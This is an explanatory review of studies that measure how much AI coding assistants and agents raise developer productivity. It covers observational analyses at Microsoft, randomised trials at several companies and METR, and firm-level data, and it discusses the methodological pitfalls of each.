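| The whole team is busy | Replaced the engineer's pull requests with teammates' | Copilot use did not predict teammates' output |
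| Engineers write code instead of reviewing it | Counted the reviews each engineer gave | Reviews rose with Copilot use too |
| The gain belongs to a neighbouring week | Added Copilot use in the weeks before and after | Near zero for the week before, slightly negative for the week after |
| Engineers split their work into smaller changes | Counted pull requests separately by files touched | For seven or more files: +11%, +47% and +70% at low, moderate and high use |
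| Engineers do easier work | Left out pull requests with only configuration or documentation files | +21%, +51% and +58% |
| The result depends on how use is measured | Counted days of use instead of interactions | +54% in weeks with four or more days of use |

The check on splitting is the most convincing. Pull requests that touched seven or more files kept increasing with use, while those that touched one file, or two to six, became more common from low to moderate use and then levelled off or fell back. If engineers had divided the same work into more pieces, the number of small pull requests should have risen most.

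A rise in large pull requests doesn't prove that engineers took on bigger jobs, because an AI tool may spread the same job over more files. Suppose an engineer completes ten pull requests a week, two of them large. If Copilot adds a test file to a third, and touching seven files instead of six makes it count as large, the number of large pull requests rises by 50%, from two to three, with no additional work finished. But moving pull requests between size groups can't raise the total, so it doesn't explain the overall gain.

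The check for easier work is weaker because file types separate code from documentation, but not easy code changes from hard ones. Correcting a spelling mistake in an error message and fixing a fault that appears once a month can both involve changing a single source file. The larger estimates after removing configuration and documentation work are also not fully comparable with the main result, because they cover only code in Azure DevOps, one of the services where Microsoft engineers keep their code. Copilot's apparent effect may differ there.

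The checks with office software and teammates' output are placebo tests, also called negative controls. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid one. First, the tool must not affect the placebo outcome or, if the placebo is a substitute for the tool, the substitute must not affect the real outcome. Second, the placebo must be open to the same suspected bias as the main comparison.

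AI in office software meets the second condition only for some biases. If engineers were more enthusiastic about AI in productive weeks, they would probably use it more in documents and email as well as in code, and the check would detect this. But a week of straightforward coding tasks wouldn't necessarily lead an engineer to use more AI in documents. Heavy use of office AI may even indicate a week full of meetings and planning, with few pull requests.

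Teammates' output is a good check for shared deadlines, but it can't detect one engineer's easy week. It may also fail the first condition, because an engineer who opens more pull requests gives teammates more to review. *Negative controls*, an article on the method's limits, warns that two opposite biases can produce a result near zero. Here, a release could raise everyone's output while the extra reviewing lowered teammates' output, and the two effects might roughly cancel out.

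The rise in reviews shows that engineers weren't finishing more changes by reviewing less. But reviews would also rise if engineers were more energetic in weeks of heavy Copilot use, in ways that coding and browser hours don't capture. The rise doesn't prove that the main estimate is too high, because Copilot may help engineers review or leave them more time for it. Still, it makes reviews poor evidence that the model has removed the effect of busy weeks.

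The timing check is also ambiguous. Copilot use in one week didn't predict pull requests in the next, as it should have if a lasting condition, such as a long productive spell, explained the gain. Heilman and colleagues conclude that the association is specific to the same week. But if Copilot speeds up coding, it should also have some effect on the following week, because an engineer can start a change on Thursday and open the pull request the next Tuesday. This delay should be most common for large pull requests, which have the steepest gains. The lack of a next-week effect suggests either that most changes start and finish within a week, or that the association partly reflects engineers using Copilot more in the weeks when they finish changes.

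Counting days of Copilot use gives a higher figure than counting interactions, +54% against +41%. The researchers acknowledge that days of use are largely a proxy for days spent coding. Both measures show an increase, so the result doesn't depend on where the researchers drew the lines between low, moderate and high use, but the same hidden differences between weeks could affect both.

Heilman and colleagues say that none of the seven checks can rule out easier tasks, where the difference isn't reflected in file counts, or bursts of motivation that don't lead to longer hours. They say that only a randomised experiment could settle the question, and they consider one infeasible for measuring Copilot's overall effect.

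### Equal hours in the log

Controlling for coding time removes the effect of busy weeks only if coding time is recorded accurately. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In the paper's simulated data for 120 days, the correlation between the two is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt only reduces it to 0.33, because the ratings are a noisy measure of the heat.

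Hours in the editor and browser are likewise an imperfect measure of how much development an engineer did. Some weeks with ten logged hours include more unlogged work than others, such as testing in a separate terminal or planning a change on paper. Engineers may use Copilot more and complete more pull requests in those weeks, and the model's estimate of Copilot's effect would then include the extra pull requests.

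A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often researchers would find a statistically significant link that a confound fully explains. With 30,000 people, fairly weak relationships and a measure with conventionally good reliability, it happens 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With a noisier measure, like the one in the ice cream example, it happens 76% of the time. More data make the leftover bias easier to detect, so researchers can mistake it for an effect. A narrow range around the Microsoft estimate would therefore be weak evidence that the estimate is free of this bias.

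### Is 40.5% a lower bound?

Heilman and colleagues measure efficiency, so they expect the total benefit to be larger if Copilot also saves engineers time. But even if the model's estimate of efficiency is correct, 40.5% is not a lower bound on the effect on output, which could be smaller if engineers spend fewer hours coding.

Suppose a developer codes for 20 hours a week and completes 4 changes, and a tool then cuts the coding time for each change from 5 hours to 4.

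| With the tool, the developer | Coding hours | Changes completed | Effect on output | Estimate at equal hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes as long as before | 20 | 5 | +25% | +25% |
| Stops after the usual 4 changes | 16 | 4 | None | +25% |
| Codes for longer | 24 | 6 | +50% | +25% |

When the developer stops at 16 hours, the model compares the 4 changes finished in that time with the 3.2 that 16 hours would have produced without the tool. It still gives a gain of 25%, although the company gets no more changes than before. The estimate at equal hours is a lower bound on the effect on output if coding hours stay the same or rise, but it is too high if they fall.

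The four hours saved in the middle row are the 25% gain expressed as time, so adding them to the 25% would count the same benefit twice. The total benefit would exceed the estimate if Copilot also saved time that the model leaves out, for example by making a meeting unnecessary.

The difficulty is that coding time has two roles. It is a confound, because busy weeks bring more coding, more Copilot use and more pull requests. It is also a mediator, a step through which the tool affects the outcome, because Copilot may change how long engineers code and therefore how much they finish. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain that controlling for a mediator blocks the part of the effect that passes through it. This is harmless if researchers want only the direct effect, here Copilot's effect on pull requests with coding time held fixed. But their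 estimate of it will be wrong if something unrecorded influences both coding time and pull requests.

Task difficulty is an obvious candidate, since hard tasks take more coding hours and produce fewer changes. In this invented example, a developer wastes four hours a week correcting an AI tool's suggestions and finishes no additional changes.

| Week's work | AI tool | Coding hours | Changes completed |
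|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 16 | 4 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 20 | 4 |
| Hard | No | 20 | 2 |
| Hard | Yes | 24 | 2 |

Two of these weeks have 20 coding hours. The one with AI has 4 changes and the one without has 2, so comparing weeks with equal hours would suggest that the tool doubles output. But the developer without AI took 20 hours only because the work was hard. If the tool saved four hours instead of wasting them, the same comparison would make it look harmful. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, warns that controlling for a mediator of this kind can show a direct effect where there is none.

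Another textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), explains that comparing people with equal values of a variable the treatment could affect generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged. The Microsoft estimate is therefore easiest to trust if Copilot barely changes coding hours. But then there are few saved coding hours to add to the estimate, so there is little reason to call it a lower bound. Removing coding time from the model wouldn't help, because the estimate would again include the effect of busy weeks.

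### Command-line agents in early 2026

Murphy-Hill and colleagues used a different method to study Claude Code and Copilot CLI between 5 January and 29 April 2026. They used the records of people who didn't use the tools to predict what adopters would have done without them, then compared adopters with this prediction, called a synthetic control. Microsoft engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the estimate is of the added effect of command-line agents.

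The researchers built the prediction in four steps.

1. They took engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 to 11 January.
2. They sampled engineers who never used either tool, divided them at random into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day.
3. A statistical model learned how the adopters' daily average had moved with the ten group averages over the 461 days before 5 January.
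4. The model used the ten averages from the next 115 days to predict the adopters' output without the tools.

Both groups included only engineers who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. The researchers also removed people with unusually few or many pull requests, though keeping them didn't change the direction of the result.

As a simplified example with one comparison group, suppose adopters merged 0.50 pull requests a day before the rollout and the comparison group merged 0.40, so adopters merged 1.25 times as many. If the comparison group merges 0.44 a day after the rollout, the prediction for adopters is 1.25 times that, or 0.55. If they actually merge 0.66, the estimated effect is a 20% increase.

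Microsoft adopters finished an estimated 24.0% more changes per hour of coding, with a 95% range from 14.5% to 33.7%. The same method showed almost no effect when run with a false rollout date in October 2025. The gain persisted in March and April, when the range was 7.4% to 35.9%.

The method needs a comparison group that the tools don't affect. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (2015), which introduced the software the Microsoft researchers used, gives this as a condition for assuming that the earlier relationship between the groups continues. Extra reviewing could slow the comparison group, which would break this condition and exaggerate the tools' effect.

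The choice of comparison group could also bias the result, because the researchers selected people who had not used the tools by late April. Some of them may never have tried an agent because they moved to planning work or went on leave in January. If 10% of the group stopped merging code for such reasons, its average would fall by 10%, and tools with no effect would appear to raise adopters' output by about 11%. The test with the October date couldn't reveal this problem, because everyone in the comparison group was still merging code shortly before the rollout.

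### What follows from leaving out coding time

The synthetic control has no term for coding time. This is reasonable for estimating the total effect on output, which includes changes in both speed and hours. In the earlier example of a tool that cuts each change from 5 hours to 4, a perfect version of this method would estimate an increase in output of 25%, zero or 50%, depending on how many hours the developer codes with the tool.

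But the method can't show whether engineers finished more changes per hour. If adopters spent 24% longer coding, a 24% rise in pull requests would mean no gain in changes per hour. The 24.0% also can't be compared directly with the 40.5% from the earlier study. The 24.0% is the average effect of having adopted a command-line agent, while the 40.5% compares an engineer's heaviest weeks of Copilot use with weeks of none, at equal hours.

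Some of the extra pull requests may be work that engineers would previously have left undone. Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed people who had attended an internal event about these tools and received 609 responses. One engineer had split a large test project into five files and said they would never have taken on a change of that size before. Such work may still be useful, but it is probably worth less on average than the changes engineers already considered worth making.

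Leaving out coding time is a bigger problem in the study's second analysis, which compared each engineer's weeks by how many days they used a command-line agent. The analysis included engineer and week effects but no measure of effort. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use than in weeks with none, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more.

An engineer who takes three days off has fewer days to use an agent and to finish pull requests, while one who works through the weekend can have six or seven days of use and more time to finish them. Some of the rise from 15.0% to 50.1% must therefore reflect time at work, although the data can't show how much. The curve also gets steeper with more days of use, while the curve from Heilman and colleagues, who held coding time fixed, gets flatter. This difference would be expected if engineers also worked longest in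 the weeks when they used an agent on the most days, but it is only suggestive because the two studies cover different tools and measure use differently.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues call their dose-response relationship an association and acknowledge that engineers may have had easier work in weeks of heavy use. They are somewhat reassured that Heilman and colleagues still found gains after controlling for effort. That support is modest, because the Heilman study covered Copilot in the editor during 2025, and easier work could also explain some of its gains.

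The results by experience show how ordinary career changes can look like an effect of the tool. Engineers who had been at Microsoft for 5 to 15 years merged 21.5% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one. The estimate was much larger for engineers in their first year, even though the researchers excluded anyone with less than six months at the company. New employees merge more code as they settle in, so an engineer who starts using an agent during that period will merge more in the later weeks with it than in the earlier weeks without it. The engineer effect doesn't remove this kind of change.

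### Copilot CLI and Claude Code

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared the two agents among engineers who used only one of them. Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it than in weeks without an agent (range 23.0% to 26.8%). Claude Code users merged 11.4% more (range 9.4% to 13.6%).

This is surprising, because developers elsewhere generally rated Claude Code more highly. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses and pushes developers back* reports that Copilot CLI was also less popular inside Microsoft and lacked some of Claude Code's features. The researchers suggest that engineers may use the two tools for different kinds of work, and that Copilot CLI may suit Microsoft's engineers better because Microsoft owns its maker, GitHub, but is only a customer for Claude Code.

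The first explanation could account for the whole gap. If engineers give Claude Code long, difficult tasks and use Copilot CLI for many small ones, Copilot CLI will produce more pull requests even if Claude Code saves more work. The comparison also counts one day of use in a week the same as five. Output rises steeply with days of use, so a gap would appear if Copilot CLI users opened their tool on more days.

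The two groups of users may also differ. Microsoft introduced Claude Code through selected divisions and individuals, while Copilot CLI was available more widely. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*, the company had also opened Claude Code to designers and project managers. Most of them probably merged too few pull requests to enter the study, but the researchers didn't select people by job title. The study also counts only pull requests in Azure DevOps, so an engineer who moved to a project hosted elsewhere would appear to finish less.

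This also isn't a comparison of Microsoft's AI models with Anthropic's, because GitHub Copilot can run Anthropic's models. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mostly used Copilot with Claude Opus when they prepared their paper. Some engineers may have been using the same model through either tool.

Microsoft employees carried out the research, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose that the company encourages the use of AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They report no explicit pressure but accept that their position may have shaped their questions and interpretation. This possible bias matters most for the comparison between the two agents, because the result favours Copilot CLI, which Microsoft sells, over an agent it buys from another company.

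Shortly after the study's data ended, Microsoft announced internally that most engineers would lose Claude Code and should switch to Copilot CLI. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, links the cancellations to the expense of AI tools. The researchers ended their data before the switch because engineers who had to change tools would otherwise have looked like people who chose Copilot CLI.

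## What do randomised experiments find?

Companies and researchers ran several randomised experiments while many developers still worked without AI, though Microsoft's researchers later considered one on Copilot's overall effect infeasible. Experiments with the tools of 2022 to 2024 mostly found gains, with wide margins of error. A METR trial with the tools of early 2025 found that experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. METR's follow-up suggests a gain, but many developers were unwilling to work without AI, and METR doesn't trust the result.

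### What random assignment fixes

When a company randomly chooses which developers get an AI tool, those eager to use it and those about to start a busy project are equally likely to be in either group. A difference in output between the groups should then come from the tool or from chance.

But a company can randomise only the offer of a tool. Some developers ignore the offer, and some in the control group get the tool anyway, so a plain comparison of the groups understates the effect of using it. Researchers can correct for this with a method called instrumental variables. In the simplest case it is a division:

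**effect of using the tool = difference in output between the groups ÷ difference in the share using it**

Suppose developers who are offered the tool complete 1.04 changes a week and those who aren't complete 1.00. If 42% of the first group and 2% of the second use the tool, the effect of using it is 0.04 ÷ 0.40, or 0.10 changes a week. This assumes that the offer affects output only by getting people to use the tool. Dividing by 0.40 also multiplies any chance difference between the groups by 2.5, so low take-up makes an estimate much less certain.

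### Copilot at three companies, 2022 to 2023

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest randomised evidence, from experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The experiments tested GitHub Copilot when it was still mainly a code-completion tool. The companies ran them to decide whether to adopt Copilot and later shared the data. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

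In September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Microsoft started its trial and emailed about half of the participants an invitation to sign up for Copilot. Only 8.5% did so in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5%, but by April developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft gave them access. The two groups therefore differed substantially in their use of Copilot for only a short part of the eight-month trial.

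Accenture's trial began in July 2023 in Southeast Asia. The company trained the treated developers and asked managers to encourage them to use the tool, and take-up levelled off at around 60%. The electronics company invited everyone in random order within about six weeks in autumn 2023, so it had little time to compare people with and without access.

Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks when take-up differed more between the two groups. Their main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors they report.

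| Company | Developers analysed | Effect of using Copilot on pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics company | 3,030 | +54.0% | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26.1% | 6% to 46% |

The combined estimate is a gain of 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 46.3%. That range runs from a gain a manager might not notice to one that would change a department substantially. The later estimates for other tools at Google and Microsoft (17.5%, 24.0% and 40.5%) all lie within the interval, so we can't use the experiments to choose between them.

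Each company's weight in the combined figure depends on the precision of its estimate. Based on the standard errors, Microsoft contributes about 64%, Accenture 30% and the electronics company 6%, although the electronics company supplied most of the developers. Even Microsoft's result is uncertain because output varied so much. Its developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, and about 63% of the weekly records in the data had none. At that level of output, a 27% gain is about one more pull request a month.

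Without the weighting, Microsoft's estimate drops from 27.4% to 10.5%, and the combined estimate drops to 18.7%, with an interval from about −11% to 48%. Cui and colleagues have a sound reason for the weighting, since weeks in which both groups use Copilot equally provide little evidence of its effect. But if Copilot's benefit changed during the trial, the weighted estimate mostly reflects the weeks when the groups' use differed most, such as those in March 2023.

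Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial in 2023, after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect of Copilot was a 39% drop in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Records of who used Copilot were incomplete, so Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main result. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21.3%.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that some randomised field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests, while others found a significant rise. These results conflict less than that suggests. Of the two reports they cite for no significant change, one is Microsoft's diary trial and the other is an earlier paper by the same six economists. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives field-experiment estimates of 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests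 at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture, but warns that they are imprecise. Although these estimates are positive, they may not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

### The same developers without the benefit of randomisation

Cui and colleagues also analysed their data with difference-in-differences, ignoring the random assignment. The resulting estimates were 7.6% at Microsoft, 52.7% at Accenture and 1.7% at the electronics company. The Microsoft figure was about a quarter of the experimental estimate, and the Accenture figure almost three times the experimental estimate.

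We can't tell from this comparison how far observational studies go wrong, or in which direction. Each observational estimate falls within the wide experimental interval for the same company, so the gaps could be due to chance. The combined observational estimate is 6.2%, with a standard error of only 1.7 points. That small standard error is misleading because it makes the estimate look far more certain than the experimental 26.1% but doesn't include the bias from people choosing when to adopt.

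### Who gained most?

At Microsoft, using Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 39% among developers with less than the median time at the company and by 13% among the rest. By job level, the estimated increases were 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones. Newer employees were also more likely to adopt Copilot (81.6% compared with 72.1%).

Cui and colleagues conclude that less experienced developers gained more, but the evidence for this is not strong. In the weighted analysis, if the true effects were equal, a gap at least as large as the one by length of service would arise by chance about 21% of the time, and one at least as large as the gap by job level about 13% of the time. Both gaps are statistically significant in the unweighted analysis, but only because the estimates for longer-serving and senior developers are negative, at −18% and −20%. The estimated effect is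 higher for less experienced developers in both analyses, but the size of the difference, and whether Copilot helped senior developers at all, depend on the weighting.

At Accenture, the number of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) nearly doubled, but the share that succeeded, a measure of quality, fell by 17%. Developers may have been accepting suggestions and then running the build to find out whether they worked. Microsoft's data showed no fall in the success rate.

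### A set task at Google, 2024

Counting pull requests doesn't show whether each one took less time. Paradis and colleagues measured time directly by giving 96 Google engineers the same task in June and July 2024. The engineers had to add a message-logging service to an existing change of ten files and 474 lines, update the tests and get them all to pass. A randomly chosen half could use code completion, a tool that adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that edited code in response to a written request. The other half turned all three off.

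The average time was 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, a difference of 16%. After adjusting for seniority, usual coding hours and use of AI, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%. The 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result narrowly misses statistical significance. The unadjusted difference was significant. Individual times ranged from 4 to 271 minutes, which explains why 96 people weren't enough for a precise estimate.

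Developers who spend 21% less time on each task can finish 27% more tasks per hour. That is close to the 26% rise in pull requests among Copilot users, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the time saving comes from a single afternoon's task and the rise in pull requests covers months of work that included meetings, reviews and weeks with no code.

The trial is also consistent with the later finding that active coding time per change didn't fall when Google developers adopted Transform Code. Everyone in the trial had to meet the same requirements and could then stop, whereas developers at work can spend the time they save improving the change. The trial's control group also had to work without code completion, which most developers who didn't adopt Transform Code could use.

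Paradis and colleagues found no sign that junior engineers gained more than senior ones. Their estimates suggested slightly larger gains for senior engineers, but were far too uncertain to contradict the Microsoft result. The engineers were new to the code, which probably gave AI more chance to help than it would have had on a project they knew well.

### Experienced developers in their own projects, early 2025

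In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR studied 16 developers as they completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, most of them meant to take two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they chose, or none. They mainly used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

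This design has two advantages over counting pull requests. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers matter much less. The developers also defined the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%. METR adjusted for task difficulty because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. At 19% more time per task, a developer finishes about 16% fewer tasks per hour.

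The developers reported their own times and knew which tasks allowed AI, which could have biased the result. But they believed AI was helping, so a bias towards that belief would have shortened the reported times with AI and made the slowdown look smaller. METR also recorded developers' screens and got similar results with other measures of time.

In the recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. METR thinks the size of the projects and the unwritten knowledge needed to work on them also contributed to the slowdown.

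Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the forecast length of the task, when AI was allowed. A company that tracked lines of code would have reported a large productivity gain, even though METR found that the same work took longer with AI.

The result applies to a narrow group of 16 developers, chosen for their expertise, working on projects where an outsider's help is least useful. METR warned against applying it to new projects or unfamiliar code. Coding agents have also improved greatly since early 2025, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

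### Believed and measured speed

The trial's finding about developers' beliefs may remain true for longer than its finding about their speed. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After months of using it, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, although they had actually taken 19% longer with it. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

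The developers could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks actually took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which would be easy to mistake for taking less time.

People can also underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes an early Copilot trial in which freelancers completed a small, self-contained programming task 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. The safest conclusion is that self-reports can be far off in either direction, so a company can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

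Newer surveys report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a data dashboard that isn't much needed.

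Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen AI users may have been more likely to respond. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold rise in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group.

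The 2026 claims could still be true, because most of the experiments we might compare them with tested tools from 2024 or earlier, and AI could have become far more useful since then.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to update its earlier estimate. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. By then, many were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR published the results in February 2026 in a post, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which also gives reasons not to rely on them.

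| Developers | Period of the tools | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from 19% slower to 18% faster among returning developers is only tentative evidence of rapid progress, because the two intervals overlap slightly and the six people who didn't return may have differed from the ten who did.

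The more serious problem was that a growing share of developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

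Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves no time on six of them and halves the time on the other four, cutting the total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20%. If the developer holds those four tasks back from a trial, even a perfectly run trial of the other six will show no time saved.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the tasks they completed without AI were unusually easy, which again makes AI look less helpful. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work without AI.

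METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers. That is probably right, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and in the first trial their expectations about AI were wrong. Developers who refuse to work without a tool clearly value it, but it may not save them time.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the follow-up data, found a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations seem to have been somewhat accurate by then, so the tasks they held back could well have shown larger savings. The reanalysis can't show how much larger, since nobody timed those tasks.

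The unreliable times are another source of error, because developers often did other work while an agent ran. Counting the whole wait made AI look slower than it was, while counting only their own typing may have made it look faster. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in the code or the amount of tests and documentation, so the times don't always compare equal work.

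### Has a later result replaced these trials?

METR considered several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to a single condition would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the condition, but people who insist on AI would be even less willing to join, and the results would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the work would be less realistic.

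METR piloted a version of the last idea in November 2026 (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 from February 2026 or Fable 5 from June. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

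All participants could use AI, so the pilot avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it, but it can't show how much AI helps compared with having none. The 1.8 is the gain from replacing one 2026 model with another on a single task. Success on that task is measured by running time, which an agent can check and improve by trial and error, so the gain on ordinary software work could be quite different.

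Another METR estimate comes from modelling. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as valuable and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the calculation's assumptions and conclusion.

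As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller research updates, included no repeat of the trial comparing developers with and without AI. The 2025 finding of a slowdown is out of date, and no comparable experiment has yet produced a reliable figure for the agents developers use now.

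## Do extra changes lead to more finished software?

A change is worth something to a company only if it ends up in software someone uses. The largest studies of AI coding tools suggest that the amount of code and the number of changes rise substantially after developers adopt the tools, while the amount of finished software rises much less. But finished software is hard to count, so the real gap may be smaller than it looks.

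### One faster stage

In this invented example, a feature takes 10 working days from the decision to build it until its release. Coding takes 3 days, review takes 2, and planning, testing and the release itself take the other 5. An AI tool then makes coding twice as fast.

| | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Coding twice as fast | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 8.5 |
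| Coding twice as fast, review a day longer | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Doubling the speed of coding cuts delivery time by 15%, and if review then takes a day longer, the saving drops to 5%. If review takes a day and a half longer, nothing is left of it. The general rule, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is:

**new delivery time ÷ old delivery time = (1 − coding's share) + (coding's share ÷ how many times faster coding becomes)**

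With a share of 0.3, even instant coding saves only 30%.

If reviewers have time to spare, a team can release more features each month even though each takes nearly as long as before, because developers can start a second feature while the first waits for review. If reviewers are already busy, the extra changes wait in a queue.

### What happened at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines finished work as well as code. It uses about 300 million records of work by some 700,000 people at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, whose software shows firms what their engineering teams are doing. They cover code, tasks, calendars, staffing and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Jellyfish checked the paper for confidential information but not for scientific content.

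The study measures finished work using issues and epics from task-tracking software such as Jira. An issue is a task, such as fixing a bug, and counts as resolved once the code is in use. An epic is a whole project or feature.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long each firm took to complete security checks, legal approval and small trials, which should have little to do with how fast the firm was growing. That is plausible, but a firm with an ambitious product plan might speed up its approvals.

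| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Issues resolved | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| Epics resolved | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

For agents, the estimates rule out that finished work rose by more than 12% of its earlier average. A rise of 5% or 8% would still fit the data, so the estimates don't show that agents had no effect. The contrast between 12% and 30% is also less clear-cut than it looks, because 12% is the top of a range, while 30% is a central estimate with its own range.

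Firms could also have become more productive by finishing the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but they can only rule out a fall of more than 13.8% in engineers. If firms had resolved the same number of issues with 10% fewer engineers, output per engineer would have risen by 11%, and the study might not have detected the change.

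These effects on code are smaller than those in most studies of individual users. Chen and Stratton think this is because they date adoption by firm, so their averages include people who rarely or never use the tool. Suppose 40% of a firm's developers use an agent and each writes 50% more code. If everyone wrote the same amount before, the firm's total rises by only 20%. The firm-wide figure is more useful to a firm deciding whether to pay for agents. It also reflects any time non-users lose reviewing their colleagues' extra code.

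The estimates above are from the August 2026 version of the paper. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026, covering 655 firms and 445 million records.

### How review can hold back output

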